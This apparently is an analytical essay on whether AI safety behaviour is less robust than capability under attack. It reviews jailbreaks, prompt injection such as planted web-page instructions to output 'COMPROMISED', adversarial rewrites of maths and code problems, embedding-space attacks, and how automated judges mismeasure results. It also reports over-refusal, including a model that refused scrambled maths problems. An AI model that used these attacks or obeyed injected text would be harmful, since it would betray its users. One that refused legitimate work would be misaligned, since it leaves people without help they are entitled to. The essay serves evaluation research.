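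However, a loss of 1.69 units on a maths test would not necessarily be an equal and opposite change. The unit depends partly on how much the tested models differ from one another, and they may differ much more in refusal than in maths. Item response theory can correct for easy and hard items within each test, but it does not give safety and capability a common unit.

### Refusal, harmful help and nonsense

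A maths answer is right or wrong, and gibberish is wrong. With a harmful request, gibberish is neither a refusal nor harmful help. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests before and after two different disturbances, with these invented results:

| | Refusals | Harmful compliance | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| After a jailbreak | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| After damage to the model's parameters | 60 | 2 | 38 |

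The damage lowers the refusal rate by 39 points and the jailbreak lowers it by four, so reporting only refusals makes the damage look far worse. Reporting only harmful compliance reverses the ranking, because compliance rises by one point with the damage and by four with the jailbreak. Neither number alone describes the damaged model properly, since it does hardly any additional harm but has lost much of its safety behavior and no longer recognizes and declines many of the requests.

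The definition of "safe" can change whether capability looks more fragile than safety. Suppose someone damages a model until it produces only random characters. Its maths accuracy is zero, but its safety score is 100% if "safe" means "not harmful", so capability seems to be the fragile behavior. If "safe" means "refused", both scores are zero. A fair comparison has to report refusals, harmful compliance and nonsense, and count nonsense as a failure to keep the behavior for both safety and capability. It should give the rate of harmful compliance separately for readers who care about danger. A coherent answer that explains the risks without giving usable help should count as a refusal.

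Leaving out the incoherent responses is risky because the requests that still get coherent responses may be the easy ones. In the last row, 60 of the 62 coherent responses (97%) are refusals, which makes the damaged model look almost as safe as before.

Automated judges don't reliably separate these outcomes. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four small models (trained them further) on ordinary tasks, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Some of the models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions had learned to give short answers, so they replied to harmful questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, an automated safety judge from Meta, labeled many of these replies unsafe, although they showed a loss of capability rather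 than a loss of safety.

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) warns of the same error in experiments that alter a model's internal activity. These alterations can damage the model's language before they meaningfully change its behavior. The paper adds a second judge to check whether a response carries out the harmful request.

A model can also write fluently but contradict itself from one answer to the next, which is a less obvious kind of incoherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested for this by asking models the same questions repeatedly. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data to study misbehavior often did, including on questions about AI safety. A single harmful answer from such a model therefore can't show whether the model has acquired a new and stable tendency or is just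 incoherent.

### Over-refusal and the threshold for refusing

The refusal rate on harmful requests also depends on both how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses requests in general. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high scores on two major refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

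Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means that refusals distinguish better between harmful and harmless requests. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more of everything.

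Suppose that the model whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99% to 95% originally refused 10% of harmless requests. If it still refuses 10% of them, *d′* has fallen from 3.6 to 2.9, and the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it now refuses only 2.5% of them, *d′* is unchanged, and the model has only become more willing to answer, as it might after an instruction to be more helpful. Harmful answers increase by the same amount in both cases, but the causes differ and may need different remedies.

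Both a model's threshold and its ability to tell cases apart can change. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, found that *d′* barely moved between two generations of DeepSeek's models, from 1.27 to 1.32, while *c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model mainly leaned more toward acting. GPT-5.5 also leaned more toward acting than GPT-5.4, but its *d′* rose from 1.37 to 1.78, so it had become better at telling the cases apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that changing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, mostly moves the threshold.

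These formulas assume that harmful and harmless requests form two normal distributions with equal spread. *d′* also depends on which harmless requests the tester picks. Reporting *H* and *F* side by side doesn't require the assumption about distributions, and it is enough to show when a model refuses nearly everything.

### When the judge is wrong

Maths problems have answer keys, so people rarely disagree about whether an answer is correct, although a program may occasionally misread one. Harm is harder to judge because it has no universally valid definition, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They point out that one widely used benchmark includes drug questions about conduct that is illegal only in some countries, and they suggest testing with requests that nearly all developers would want a model to refuse. Deciding what a request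 is for can also be difficult. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, and their own labels for 100 prompts matched its labels 78% of the time.

Once a tester has settled on a definition, it is possible to work out what a judge's mistakes do to the result. Let *a* be the true share of attacks that succeed. The judge recognizes some fraction of the real successes, called the true positive rate or TPR, which contributes TPR·*a* to the measured rate. It also wrongly flags some fraction of the remaining 1 − *a*, called the false positive rate or FPR, which contributes FPR·(1 − *a*). On average, then,

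E(measured rate) = TPR·*a* + FPR·(1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attacks break equally often (*a* = 0.5). The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it scores one at 0.46 and the other at 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The second system looks considerably less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily.

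If the judge's error rates stay the same before and after a disturbance, the measured change in the failure rate is the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the first system's error rates, a true rise in failures from 1% to 5% is measured as a rise from 16.6% to 19.0%. The increase appears to be 1.14-fold instead of fivefold, and the loss in log-odds appears to be 0.16 instead of 1.65. Safety would then seem to have fallen less than maths on all four scales.

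The error can also go the other way, making safety seem to fall when the model has given no harmful help. This happens if an attack makes the model babble and the judge mistakes the babble for harmful help, because the FPR then rises along with the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues mention this risk for attacks that append strings of meaningless characters. They also cite researchers who found that two judges often misread a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful. Beyer and colleagues point out that allowing many attempts makes false positives worse. With an FPR of 1%, a model that never misbehaves has about a 40% chance of seeming to fail at least once in 50 independent attempts.

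Someone who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

That requires people to label a sample of responses separately for each model and each type of attack. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking at least a small sample, such as 100 responses. They compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

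### Small samples and clean results

Other details of the setup can matter as much as the judge. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to append to a request, against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of formatting, numerical precision and permitted characters. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Safety datasets are also small, typically 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%.

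Samples of that size may not settle the maths example either. Suppose each of the four rates comes from 500 separate items. Safety fell by 0.84 more than capability in log-odds, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.9, which includes zero. Capability fell by six percentage points more than safety, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11. The same data therefore give fairly good evidence that capability fell further in percentage points, but only weak evidence that safety fell further in log-odds. The log-odds evidence is weak because the model failed to refuse only five times before the disturbance. Using the same items before and after the disturbance would usually narrow both intervals.

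A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the true failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this limit for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. If a model fails with probability *p* on each prompt, independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^520. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 0.57%, so the test rules out failure rates above about one in 174 with 95% confidence. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still show no failures 59.4% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

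A clean result can still be strong evidence about common failures. Observing 520 clean responses multiplies the odds by about 14 in favor of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate, but by only 1.3 in favor of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test.

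Ratios are especially uncertain when a model has no observed failures before an attack. Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests before the attack and fails to refuse 5% of them during it. Its true starting failure rate could be between zero and 0.57%, so even if the 5% is exact, the failure rate may have grown ninefold or a thousandfold. The fall in the refusal rate is between 4.4 and 5 percentage points.

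## Attacks on capability

Some researchers have measured *C*₁, the failure rate for capability under attack, by trying to make AI systems fail at arithmetic, maths, programming and the board game Go. These attacks must leave the right answer unchanged. If someone alters a maths problem and the model correctly solves the altered version, the model hasn't failed, even if its answer no longer matches the original answer key. So a fall in score means little until we know how the attacker searched and who checked that the task was unchanged.

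### Arithmetic

In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to make language models fail at adding one-digit numbers. They asked an attacking model to supply the missing argument in a text that starts with "2 + 2 = Z" and ends with "2 + 2 = 5", then inserted the argument into the addition problem they gave the target model. They kept the argument if the target model produced the chosen wrong answer, and otherwise tried again.

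Arguments for wrong answers fooled every model tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, although the Claude models were the hardest to fool. Larger versions of PaLM 2 did not seem more resistant than smaller ones. Even very poor arguments could work. One added 2 and 2 to get 4, set 4 equal to 5, and concluded that the answer was 5. Getting a model to give a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting it to give any wrong answer.

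These attacks are unlikely to change the right answer, because 2 + 2 is 4 whatever text comes with it. One type is more debatable because it repeats the line "Z=10" many times and then asks for Z, which a model could reasonably take to be 10. The researchers also ran a version that ends by asking for 2 + 2, which removes this ambiguity.

They then trained a version of PaLM 2 to resist the attacks. Before training, a separate set of hand-written attacks worked with "extremely high probability". Training made all but one of them less effective, and the trained model withstood thousands of repetitions of a false equation. However, small changes to the end of the prompt could make an attack work again, and too much training damaged other skills. After about 1,000 steps, the model became much worse at copying short strings of digits or letters. Having a larger model revise the answers of a model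 without this training helped almost as much. The larger model was told to trust what it knew over what the prompt claimed.

### Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained an attacking program through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned to win by capturing a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that the attacking program won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 steps per move. The attack could still succeed when KataGo searched ten million steps. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat a range of superhuman programs.

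The rules of Go decide who won, so nobody needs to check that the task is unchanged. Tseng and colleagues also point out that it is easy to teach a human novice to defend against the attack.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to train the program on positions that show the attack. This cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but after further training against the defended program, the attacker won 92% of games, using 8% as much computing power as the defense. The second was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final attacker won 90% of games against the final defender, and a separately trained attacker won 81% with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Increasing the defender's search to 65,536 steps per move reduced the final attacker's win rate to 42%. The third defense, rebuilding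 the program around a different type of neural network, did not remove the weakness.

These results show that an attacker can almost completely defeat a very strong capability. They are weaker evidence about language models, which learn from much more varied material than games against themselves. The attackers also had a lot of compute. One needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of games against the final defender at a moderate level of search, whereas the best documented attack on language models' maths allowed 20 revisions per problem.

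### CatAttack

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) looked for irrelevant text that makes models fail at maths. The researchers started with 2,000 problems and kept the 1,618 that the model DeepSeek V3 solved correctly. GPT-4o then added text before or after each problem and used V3's answers to revise it for up to 20 rounds. Another model compared each answer with the known solution. This search, called CatAttack, succeeded on 574 problems, or 35%.

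V3 was a less expensive stand-in for DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering. Of the 574 altered problems, 114 (20%) also led R1 to a wrong answer. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning, although they had instructed GPT-4o to preserve it and to criticize its own changes. About 80% of those were real errors by R1, which leaves about 55 real errors, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems. R1 might have made some of these errors without the alterations, since the researchers selected problems that V3 could solve but did not check whether R1 could solve them.

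The search probably corrupted fewer than 40% of the problems overall, because selecting the attacks that transferred to R1 also selected for corrupted problems. A problem whose answer has changed will seem to fool a strong model as easily as a weak one, while a real distraction may fool only the weak one.

Rajeev and colleagues took three pieces of text from the successful attacks, each usable after any problem: advice to always save at least 20% of your earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They tested these on 225 new problems and counted an attack on a problem as successful if any of the three caused an error. R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which still leaves 95.5% of answers correct. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8.0%, or 2.83 times its usual rate.

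The tripling is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack allowed three tries at each problem. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of an error on one try, three independent tries without the added text would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, slightly more than the attack achieved. Errors probably cluster on certain problems, which would lower these baselines, so the added text may still have some effect.

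The figures for each text alone are a better guide. The advice about saving multiplied R1's errors by 1.7 and the question about 175 doubled them, but the fact about cats had no measurable effect. These estimates are rough, since 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four. The advice about saving is also sometimes relevant, since it could be read as part of a problem about a shop's income.

The added text had a clearer effect on the length of R1's responses. In 28% of cases the response grew to more than 1.5 times its original length, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run even when the answer is right.

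### Replacing single words

*MSCR* (2025) reports much larger falls from smaller changes. Its attack program goes through a problem word by word and collects possible replacements from three sources: words the target model represents similarly, a dictionary of synonyms, and another language model's predictions from the rest of the sentence. It tries the replacements one at a time until the target gives a wrong answer or none are left.

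Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in maths, fell from 94.1% to 54.8% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It lost 42% of its correct answers and made more than seven times as many errors. Across 12 open models, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 percentage points on GSM8K and by 13 to 35 points on MATH500, a harder set.

Repeated tries may account for much of this drop. The researchers ran the models with some randomness, and the search stopped at the first error. A problem with 40 words and three replacements for each allows 120 tries. If a model had a 0.5% chance of answering wrongly on each try, it would fail at least once 45% of the time, even if the replacements made no difference. But the researchers measured the drop from ordinary accuracy, which gives the model one try at each problem.

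Some of the replacements also change the problem. In one published example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases the house's value by 150%. The answer key gives a profit of $70,000. The program changed "by 150%" to "to 150%", so the house is now worth $120,000 and Josh has lost $10,000. The model under attack, Gemma 3 27B, answered $65,000, which is wrong on the natural reading of either version. But a correct answer to the new problem would not have matched the key either.

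Other published examples are harmless, such as changing "Carla" to "carla". One changes "less than" to "less Ethan", which is nonsense, though a reader can guess the intended phrase. The search for candidates can also turn up antonyms, and swapping "more" for "less" would usually change the answer. As the main safeguard, another language model checked whether each apparent error was real. The paper doesn't report a human count of how many problems kept their meaning, so it is unclear how much of the fall is genuine.

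The researchers also tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the problems altered to fool Gemma, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 97.4% to 81.5%. Retrying probably doesn't explain the drop, because the search had not targeted o3. o3 lost 78% as many points as Gemma, whereas only 20% of CatAttack's successes on V3 carried over to R1. A capital letter that happens to cause an error in Gemma should rarely cause one in a much stronger model, so the alterations probably changed the correct answers to many of the problems.

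### When the right answer changes

A few corrupted problems can look like a serious loss of capability. Suppose a share *v* of the altered problems keep their answers, and the model gets a fraction *f* of those wrong. On the other problems, a model that correctly solves the new version will nearly always disagree with the old key. The measured error rate is then roughly

*vf* + (1 − *v*)

If the attack changes the correct answers to 4% of the problems, a model with a true error rate of 2% appears to have an error rate of 5.9%, almost three times as high, even though it is as good at maths as before.

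Searching for changes that make a model fail increases the risk of corrupting the problem, because the search stops when the model's answer doesn't match the key, and a change that alters the correct answer easily causes a mismatch. If one in 100 possible changes alters the correct answer, an attacker who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of trying at least one that does. Greater skill doesn't protect a model from this, because a correct solution to the corrupted problem still counts as an error.

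This problem is milder for jailbreaks than for attacks on maths problems, where checking a response against the answer key doesn't reveal that the attack has changed the problem. A jailbreak can also reword a request so much that it no longer asks for anything harmful, but a judge who reads the response can notice that it gives no dangerous help.

Telling the attacking model to be careful is not enough, since 40% of the problems among the CatAttack transfers were corrupted. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) similarly generates distracting documents with a prompt requiring that the correct answer "MUST remain exactly the same", but documents generated this way still need to be checked.

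Another approach is to change a problem's numbers deliberately and calculate the new answer, as in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026). This avoids using an outdated answer key, but Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, object that testers then can't tell whether a model failed at the reasoning or at harder arithmetic. Altered programming problems are easier to check, because a tester can run a trusted solution and see whether it still produces the right outputs.

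### Attacks on newer models

Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues used this kind of check in an attack on programming ability in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026). They started with textbook problems in 12 families. Each family contains an easier problem with a known fast solution and a similar one from a class with no known fast general method. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem for up to ten rounds, trying to make four other models fail. It could move the problem to a new setting, remove familiar textbook phrases, or make an easy problem look hard.

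A program ran the trusted solution on each rewrite's examples, and a model outside the group of four had to solve the rewrite. Three student programmers then compared a sample of 480 rewrites with the originals. They judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful, and the researchers removed those. A similar error rate among the unchecked rewrites could explain only a small part of the falls.

The researchers then tested 12 models, giving each one attempt per problem. Average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the easier problems and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the harder ones. The following table compares these falls with those from the maths attacks.

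| Attack | Accuracy before and after | Points lost | Growth in errors | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajeev and colleagues, R1, any of three texts | 98.5% to 95.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 times | 1.1 |
| *MSCR*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K | 94.1% to 54.8% | 39.3 | 7.6 times | 2.6 |
| *MSCR*, o3 on GSM8K problems altered to fool Gemma | 97.4% to 81.5% | 15.9 | 7.1 times | 2.1 |
| Sayeedi and colleagues, easier problems | 86.0% to 56.4% | 29.6 | 3.1 times | 1.6 |
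| Sayeedi and colleagues, harder problems | 61.4% to 41.9% | 19.5 | 1.5 times | 0.8 |

Errors roughly tripled for R1 and on the easier programming problems, although accuracy fell by 3 points for R1 and 30 points on those problems. The programming figures are the most trustworthy because they involve no retries and have the best checks that the attacks preserved the problems' meaning.

However, results varied widely between the models included in these averages. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 12, solved 94.4% of all the rewritten easier problems, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, solved 16.4%. Sol's accuracy on them therefore fell by at most 5.6 points on average, even if it solved every original problem, though it may have fallen further on the final rewrites alone. The search targeted four other models, so an attack aimed at Sol might have done more damage.

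A rewritten problem can be harder than the original even when the answer stays the same. The rewrites average 378 words, and a programmer who knows the textbook would also find them harder to recognize. Some failures had little to do with reasoning, since nearly half of all crashes came from incomplete code or ordinary prose mixed into the code.

There appears to be no published attack that searches for inputs that lower the maths accuracy of a current leading model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, measures maths accuracy as the attacker makes more queries, as such a study should. Its comparison models include versions of Llama and DeepSeek with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than any leading model.

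In the closest test on stronger models, Golikov and colleagues applied 13 fixed changes, such as reversing every word or writing the text in a zigzag, to competition maths problems. They told the model how to undo the more complicated changes and confirmed with a program that the original could be recovered exactly. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open-weight models lost up to 54%.

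Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as a jailbreak. If so, the fall in measured capability came mostly from over-refusal and doesn't show that the model's maths is fragile.

The results for the other two leading models are encouraging, but fixed changes don't measure how a model would do against someone searching for its particular weaknesses. The results also contrast with an earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which covered research up to June 2025 and concluded that reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable as earlier models.

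In coding, most attackers work without access to the model's internals. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) identifies perhaps only one attack on code generation, from 2023, that used the model's internal calculations to guide its search. Researchers have also begun to attack agents that fix security flaws, as in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

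Attacks can make code search much less accurate. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) altered 10% of the irrelevant pieces of code in a collection so that search models would rate them as similar to a query. Before the attack, three of the models placed the right code in the top five results more than 90% of the time. Afterward, the rate was below 15% for every model tested. An agent that relied on one of these specialized search models could fail even if it writes code well.

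The evidence on agents is mixed. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents working in the command line would act on irrelevant suggestions. MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, resisted 88% of suggestions unrelated to its task, but only 50% of those tailored to it. The agents often completed the main task anyway, so these failures show poor judgment about what to do more than a loss of skill.

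*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) found that agents rarely called a tool on the wrong server, even when the alternatives were deliberately confusing. The researchers had predicted that confusing alternatives would raise the rate of these errors by at least 15 percentage points compared with random alternatives, but the errors occurred in only 108 of 54,000 runs in the standard test. The agents always had the right tools available, so the test did not cover attacks that hide the tools an agent needs.

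## The same attacker against both

CatAttack could only add text around a maths problem and had 20 chances to revise that text. Someone trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot can write the whole message and keep trying for weeks. If the second attacker succeeds more often, refusals may be easier to break than maths skills, or the second attacker may just have had more freedom and time. To find out which, a tester has to use the same attacker, with the same freedom and time, against both.

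OpenAI researchers came fairly close to testing both with the same attacker in January 2025. They used the same families of attack on maths problems, clear rules and harmful requests. Letting the model reason for longer made many of the attacks on maths fail nearly every time, but it did little to stop an adaptive attack on harmful requests. The attacks were less alike than they seem, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that safety is less robust than capability.

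### What has to match

Attackers differ in how much of the input they control. In a maths test, the attacker can't write the whole prompt, because replacing the problem would change the right answer, whereas many jailbreaks rewrite the entire request. A fairer test would keep both the maths problem and the harmful request fixed, and let the attacker add the same amount of text around each.

The attacker's access to the model matters too. Some attackers see only the model's replies, some can also see its reasoning, and others have its parameters and can calculate which changes will help most. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models that reason before they answer. Judged by their final answers, the models became more robust with longer reasoning or stayed about the same. But judged by malicious content in the reasoning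 itself, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning allowance grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer reasoning has more places for malicious content to appear.

The attack budget has to be the same for safety and capability because very large budgets break most things. With around 10,000 attempts per prompt, the attack in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) succeeded on most harmful prompts against mid-sized open models.

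An attacker who learns from the model's replies is also much stronger than one who doesn't. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, six fixed disguises, each tried on 7,826 harmful goals, produced 80 confirmed successes against Claude Opus 4.8, covering at most 1.0% of the goals. An adaptive attack, in which another model revised the prompts after seeing the replies, reached 8.5%. The fixed changes to maths problems that GPT-5.4 mostly withstood are more like the six disguises than the adaptive attack.

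The tester must also decide which failures count. In maths, a loose standard counts any wrong answer, and a strict one counts only a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. A chosen answer is usually harder to get, although requiring one made little difference in Google DeepMind's attacks on simple addition. For harmful requests, the loose standard counts any reply that isn't a refusal, and the strict one counts only harmful compliance. Using the loose standard for safety and the strict one for maths would make safety look weaker than it is.

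The last condition is how much the developer has already trained the model against such attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models on examples of successful attacks, a method called adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But models trained on attacks at the end of the text did not reliably resist attacks at the beginning.

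Safety training can even leave a model more vulnerable to an unfamiliar attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. When another model rewrote the harmful requests in ordinary language, the extra training lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 75%. When the attacker used the model's parameters to find strings of odd characters, the extra training raised the success rate from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi et al. suggest that the training covered only ordinary language.

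Developers routinely train models to resist known jailbreaks, but they probably do much less to stop misleading text from disrupting the models' maths. This makes safety look more robust than it would with equal training, while the jailbreaker's freedom to rewrite the request makes safety look less robust. It is hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

Using exactly the same text against both behaviors doesn't solve the problem. Jailbreaks can lower a model's scores on science questions, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the loss tends to be larger on benchmarks where reasoning helps more. Reasoning added 1% to accuracy on a set of biology questions and 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. But attackers selected these jailbreaks for their effect on refusals, and someone trying to lower the scores could probably lower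 them further.

### The OpenAI experiments

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. They varied both the attacker's effort and how much the model reasoned before answering. They did not train the models against the attacks in these tests.

Each maths prompt contained an instruction to ignore a marked span of text, followed by a problem. Some problems involved adding or multiplying two-digit numbers, and others were harder ones from a collection called MATH. The attacker could write anything inside the marked span except the marker that closes it. To win, the attacker had to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

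In one attack, the span contained many example problems with the kind of wrong answer the attacker wanted. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes the success rate rose before it fell. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, a model that did very little reasoning often failed to give it, probably because it couldn't follow the pattern.

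The second attack was adaptive. Another model wrote the text for the span, received the target's response, and tried again up to 25 times. More reasoning reduced the attack's success on maths as well.

The strongest attack used the models' parameters. The attacker inserted optimized numbers directly where the model represents words internally, instead of writing words. With no limit on their size, the success rate quickly approached 100%. When the researchers kept the numbers to a normal size, more reasoning helped the models resist on nearly all the tasks, but an attacker who inserted enough numbers still did well. The models struggled most when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. So the maths results depend on the kind of access the attacker had, and ordinary users don't have access to the parameters.

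Zaremba and colleagues also tested rules that are not about maths. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning reduced the attack's success to zero in most settings. Another test used unambiguous rules from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave. The attacker could write the whole prompt, and attacks again succeeded less often when the model reasoned more.

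On harmful requests, more reasoning helped against some attacks but not others. The researchers combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. The attack that used many examples succeeded less than 5% of the time, but a simple rewording of the requests raised this to as much as 25%, and more reasoning did not seem to help. The adaptive attacker consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned.

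| | Maths | Clear rules from the specification | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adaptive attacker writes | A marked span that the model should ignore | The whole prompt | The whole prompt |
| What counts as success | One chosen wrong answer | Breaking an unambiguous rule | A reply that a judge considers helpful for the original request |
| Effect of more reasoning | Attack succeeds less often | Attack succeeds less often | Little change |

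The first and last columns differ in more than the behavior under attack. The maths test tells the model to ignore a marked span containing the attacker's text. A model that does so can solve the problem as if there were no attacker, so the test largely measures whether the model follows that instruction. The models attacked in CatAttack had no such instruction. A matching safety test would put the attacker's text in a marked span beside a plain harmful request and tell the model to ignore the span. Zaremba and colleagues did not run that test, which would probably make refusals look much more robust.

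### Ambiguous rules or weak safety?

Zaremba and colleagues do not think the adaptive attack shows a failure of robustness. The attacker often began by removing the harmful intent from the request. In one published example, it turned a question about hiding a plan for self-harm into a general question about privacy technology. The model answered the new question, which OpenAI's policies may allow. The automated judge then made the mistake of comparing that answer with the original request, which is like marking an altered maths problem with the old answer key.

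Even a judge who sees the right prompt may have trouble classifying a reply, because much information has both harmful and harmless uses. Zaremba and colleagues report that human evaluators often disagree about whether a reply breaks the rules. In another published example, the judge counted a general account of how people have plagiarized academic work as help with plagiarism. On the web page test, by contrast, the human evaluators and the automated judge always agreed.

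If ambiguity is the whole explanation, models should defend clear safety rules about as well as they defended maths. The results on OpenAI's specification support this. The attacker had as much freedom there as on harmful requests, but more reasoning still helped the models. The attacker's freedom to write the whole prompt therefore can't be the only reason the models did badly on harmful requests.

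Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in open models. As the reasoning allowance grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plain harmful requests, whatever the allowance. Wu and colleagues also suggest ambiguity as a possible reason. Another possibility is that reasoning helps by letting the model reread a rule in the prompt. The prompt spelled out the rule in the first two tests, but in the third the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. A tester could separate these explanations by putting a clear refusal rule in the prompt and checking whether longer reasoning then helps with harmful requests.

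Safety-related tests can have clear answers. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a set of training tasks in which a model must decide which of several conflicting instructions has priority. A short program grades each task, and the grading stays valid when an attacker writes the conflicting instruction. Training on these tasks also made a model more resistant to prompt injection, so even a comparison that uses clear rules has to account for earlier training.

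If ambiguity is the explanation, careful judging should also eliminate most of the successful attacks. OpenAI's test with human attackers is useful here because expert human judges decided which attacks counted as successful. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they found 20 successful prompts for each level, and then the researchers tried each prompt on the other four levels.

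| Reasoning effort | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successes with prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, because their success rate per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%. That reduction is useful, but the rate is still well above zero. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 successes per level. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the increase in attempts would run from about 1.1 times to 3.8 times.

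The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. The lowest level was tested on prompts that had all worked against higher levels, and the highest on prompts that had all worked against lower ones. If prompts that beat a better-defended model are stronger, the lowest level had the harder test.

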